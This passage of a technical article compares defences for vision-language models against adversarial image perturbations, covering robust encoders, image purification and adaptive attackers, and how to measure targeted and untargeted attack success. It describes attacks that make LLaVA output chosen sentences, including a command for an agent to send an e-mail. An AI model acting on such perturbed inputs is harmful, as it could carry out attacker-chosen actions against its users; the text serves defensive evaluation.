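minimise the average of max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖².

Here E₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The inner problem closely resembles the embedding-distance attack that needs only a source image. Training pulls the perturbed image's embedding back to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

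TeCoA's loss doesn't depend on the length of an embedding. If the original encoder gives a picture the embedding (3, 4) and the retrained one gives it (6, 8), both point the same way, so their cosine similarity to every sentence is identical and TeCoA's loss is unchanged. But a language model trained on the original embeddings then receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. FARE's loss, which is the squared distance between the two embeddings, would be 25. TeCoA also trains on a fixed list of ImageNet classes, which can distort the embeddings of everything else.

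Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the embeddings of unaltered images. With training at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 293 for TeCoA and 48 for FARE. The language model therefore doesn't need retraining when a FARE encoder replaces the original encoder. Producing the FARE encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

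Class texts did help on the classes they described. At 4/255, TeCoA classified 44.3% of attacked ImageNet images correctly and FARE 33.3%. Across 13 other datasets, they were almost equal under attack (31.9% and 32.4%), but FARE did better on unaltered images, with 61.1% against 54.2%. The original CLIP scored 73.1% on the unaltered images, so both defences reduced accuracy substantially. On satellite photographs, FARE scored 18.3% and the original CLIP 62.6%.

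### Chosen sentences fail first

Schlarmann and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 7B and ran untargeted and targeted white-box attacks. The untargeted attacks pushed the model away from correct captions and answers on 500 images per dataset. The targeted attacks tried to make the model output one of six sentences, with 25 images per sentence and 10,000 steps per attack. They counted as successful only if the whole sentence appeared in the output. The table gives captioning scores and question-answering accuracy on clean images and under untargeted attack at 2/255 and 4/255, followed by the targeted attacks' success rates at the same two budgets.

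| Encoder (training budget) | MS-COCO captions, untargeted | VQAv2 accuracy, untargeted | Target sentence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0% | 100 / 100% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8% | 0 / 3.3% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0% | 0 / 2.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7% | 0 / 0% |
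| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5% | 0 / 0% |

Defences stop targeted attacks before they stop untargeted ones. Against FARE trained at 4/255, targeted attacks never produced the target sentence, but an untargeted attack at the same budget reduced the captioning score by 60% and question-answering accuracy by 55%. Both defences were trained only on untargeted examples, which supports the argument that such training also protects against targeted attacks.

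The success criteria explain some of this difference. An exact sentence is a very strict target, and the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could still make the model describe a red bus, for example, in different words.

A defence can stop a targeted attack and still leave the model giving a wrong answer. In one example, the picture showed a skier and the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". With the FARE encoder, the attack failed to produce this text, but the model wrongly described a man standing in front of a computer screen.

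The linear classifier described earlier helps explain this. Class B needed a perturbation of 0.5 and class C one of 2. If a defence halves the effect of every perturbation, these figures double to 1 and 4. An attacker with a budget of 2.5 could reach both classes before the defence but only B after it. The defence stops the targeted attack on C, but an untargeted attack can still easily fool the classifier by reaching B.

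### Robust encoders since 2025

TeCoA and FARE both briefly fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains CLIP adversarially from the start. The encoder has to match each image with its caption while an attack perturbs the image to cause a wrong match. The guidance is again text, but it comes from varied captions instead of a list of class names.

Malik, Naseer and Khan tested an encoder trained in this way on web-scale data (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026). They trained LLaVA on top of the encoder, and in one version also used adversarial training for the language model and its link to the encoder. The scores below are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, on clean images and under their strongest untargeted attack at 8/255.

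| Encoder | Captions, clean / attacked | Questions, clean / attacked | Targeted attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0% | succeeds almost always |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2% | mostly succeeds |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9% | mostly fails |
| The same, with further adversarial training | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2% | mostly fails |

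FARE did not protect against attacks that aim to produce a chosen sentence when the perturbation budget was twice the one used in its training. Malik and colleagues also say it resisted only partially at smaller budgets, although Schlarmann and colleagues found no successful attacks at 4/255. The two groups used different images and target sentences, and Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at a higher resolution.

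With the web-scale encoder, targeted attacks again fail before untargeted ones, which still cut the captioning score by more than half. This encoder loses less performance on clean images than FARE does, especially when reading text in pictures. On TextVQA, which tests this skill, the original CLIP scored 42.9%, the web-scale encoder 39.0% and FARE 31.0%.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model seems to help only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP encoder, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was zero.

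Text guidance can also work well in shorter training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight defences fine-tuned on captioned images. FARE had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in ten of the eleven published figures, but the paper's own text-guided method beat FARE in ten of eleven. Using text therefore does not have to cause the losses on ordinary images seen with TeCoA.

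### Cleaning the image

A service can also process each image before passing it to its model, to try to remove the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences against targeted transfer attacks, using 100 image pairs on each of six commercial models. The table gives average targeted success at a budget of 16/255.

| Cleaning | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
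| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned defence | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression did little to reduce the attacks' success. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did almost as well as the best learned purifier. No method reduced the strongest attack's success rate by even a third. Stronger attacks also kept more of their original success rate under DISCO, with 69% for IAU-FOA, 55% for MPCAttack and 47% for M-Attack-v2.

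These figures don't include untargeted success. Li and colleagues measured both targeted and untargeted success on four open models under two other treatments. One was added noise, and the other was DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. The undefended figures for M-Attack and FOA-Attack below are averages of their published results for each model.

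| Attack | Targeted: none / noise / DiffPure | Untargeted: none / noise / DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 44.1 / 27.8 / 15.1% | 75.3 / 59.2 / 48.3% |
| FOA-Attack | 48.6 / 30.9 / 17.4% | 79.8 / 64.4 / 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 63.3 / 50.9 / 38.5% | 92.1 / 83.0 / 78.1% |

Purifying images with DiffPure removed between 39% and 66% of the targeted successes but only 15% to 36% of the untargeted ones. After purification, MPCAttack produced its target for fewer than four images in ten but still changed the description of nearly eight in ten. The purifier also alters the images, so it may have caused some of those changes. Comparing descriptions of clean images before and after purification would show how many.

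### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks in these cleaning tests were optimised without the cleaning step. An attacker who expects cleaning can look for perturbations that survive it, so the measured drops probably overstate the protection.

Schlarmann and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations at 4/255 on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, then gave the perturbed images to LLaVA with FARE, a robust encoder. The captioning score was 105.3, about the same as on clean images. When the attack used the gradients of LLaVA with FARE, the score was 40.9. Testing with only the first attack would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

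An attack can also be too weak to reveal a defence's failures. In a test of FARE on OpenFlamingo at 4/255, an earlier attack left the captioning score at 55.6, while Schlarmann and colleagues' combination of attacks reduced it to 21.7 in less time. The number of steps matters most for targeted attacks. At 2/255, 500 steps produced the target sentence on the undefended LLaVA for 59% of images, and 10,000 steps did so for all. A tester who stopped at 500 steps might credit a defence for attacks that failed because the search was too short.

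Adding random noise to images takes little compute, but how well it works as a defence depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues added noise to each image just before LLaVA processed it, which raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. The noise still helped when the attacker optimised over many noisy copies, but not against a fully white-box attacker who adapted to the defence. They also tried warning the model in the prompt that the image might be adversarial. An earlier study found that such prompts helped, but under a stronger attack they made little difference to models without a robust encoder.

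Even an attacker without access to the model can adapt by choosing a defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks and found that defended surrogates worked better than undefended ones against defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than undefended ones did. They estimate that tests with only undefended surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. They studied only untargeted attacks, so the factor could differ for targeted ones.

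### Which measure fits which use

Suppose a content filter sorts images into "violent", "sexual" and "allowed", and blocks the first two. Someone uploading a violent image gains nothing if the filter labels it "sexual", although this counts as an untargeted success. The useful measure is the share of prohibited images that the filter allows after an attack. If the filter has only two outputs, this share equals the untargeted success rate on prohibited images. The operator also needs to know how many harmless images the defended filter blocks.

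For a system that reads medical scans, nearly any wrong finding can cause harm, so accuracy under untargeted attack matters most. Even if the targeted success rate is low, an attack could still make the system miss a tumour and report some other condition. A targeted test is also useful where someone might profit from a particular diagnosis, as in insurance fraud.

Ordinary accuracy matters just as much here, because most scans have not been attacked. The VQAv2 results for LLaVA illustrate the trade-off, although the questions aren't medical. FARE trained at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 30.5 points. If all errors are equally bad, the defence helps overall only when attackers have altered more than 6.2 / (6.2 + 30.5), or about 17%, of the images.

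Steady accuracy under attack can also be a misleading sign of robustness. On one of Schlarmann and colleagues' datasets, which contains tissue samples with two possible labels, FARE's accuracy was 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack at 4/255. Guessing would do as well, and even a useless classifier that gives every image the same label would lose no accuracy under attack.

A web-browsing agent can turn an answer into an action, so the worst outcome is usually a specific action, such as sending a message or visiting a malicious page. One of Schlarmann and colleagues' six targets was a command to send an e-mail. LLaVA produced it for all 25 images at both perturbation budgets when it used the original CLIP, but never when it used a robust encoder. Counting only exact matches suits this case because a command generally has to be exact to work. If the attacker only wants to spread a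 false claim, a test should also count paraphrases.

An agent that views many pages is safe only if attacks very rarely succeed. If none of 150 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who placed 50 independent images in an agent's path would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Untargeted errors matter too, because an agent that misreads a price or a button can do damage that nobody planned.
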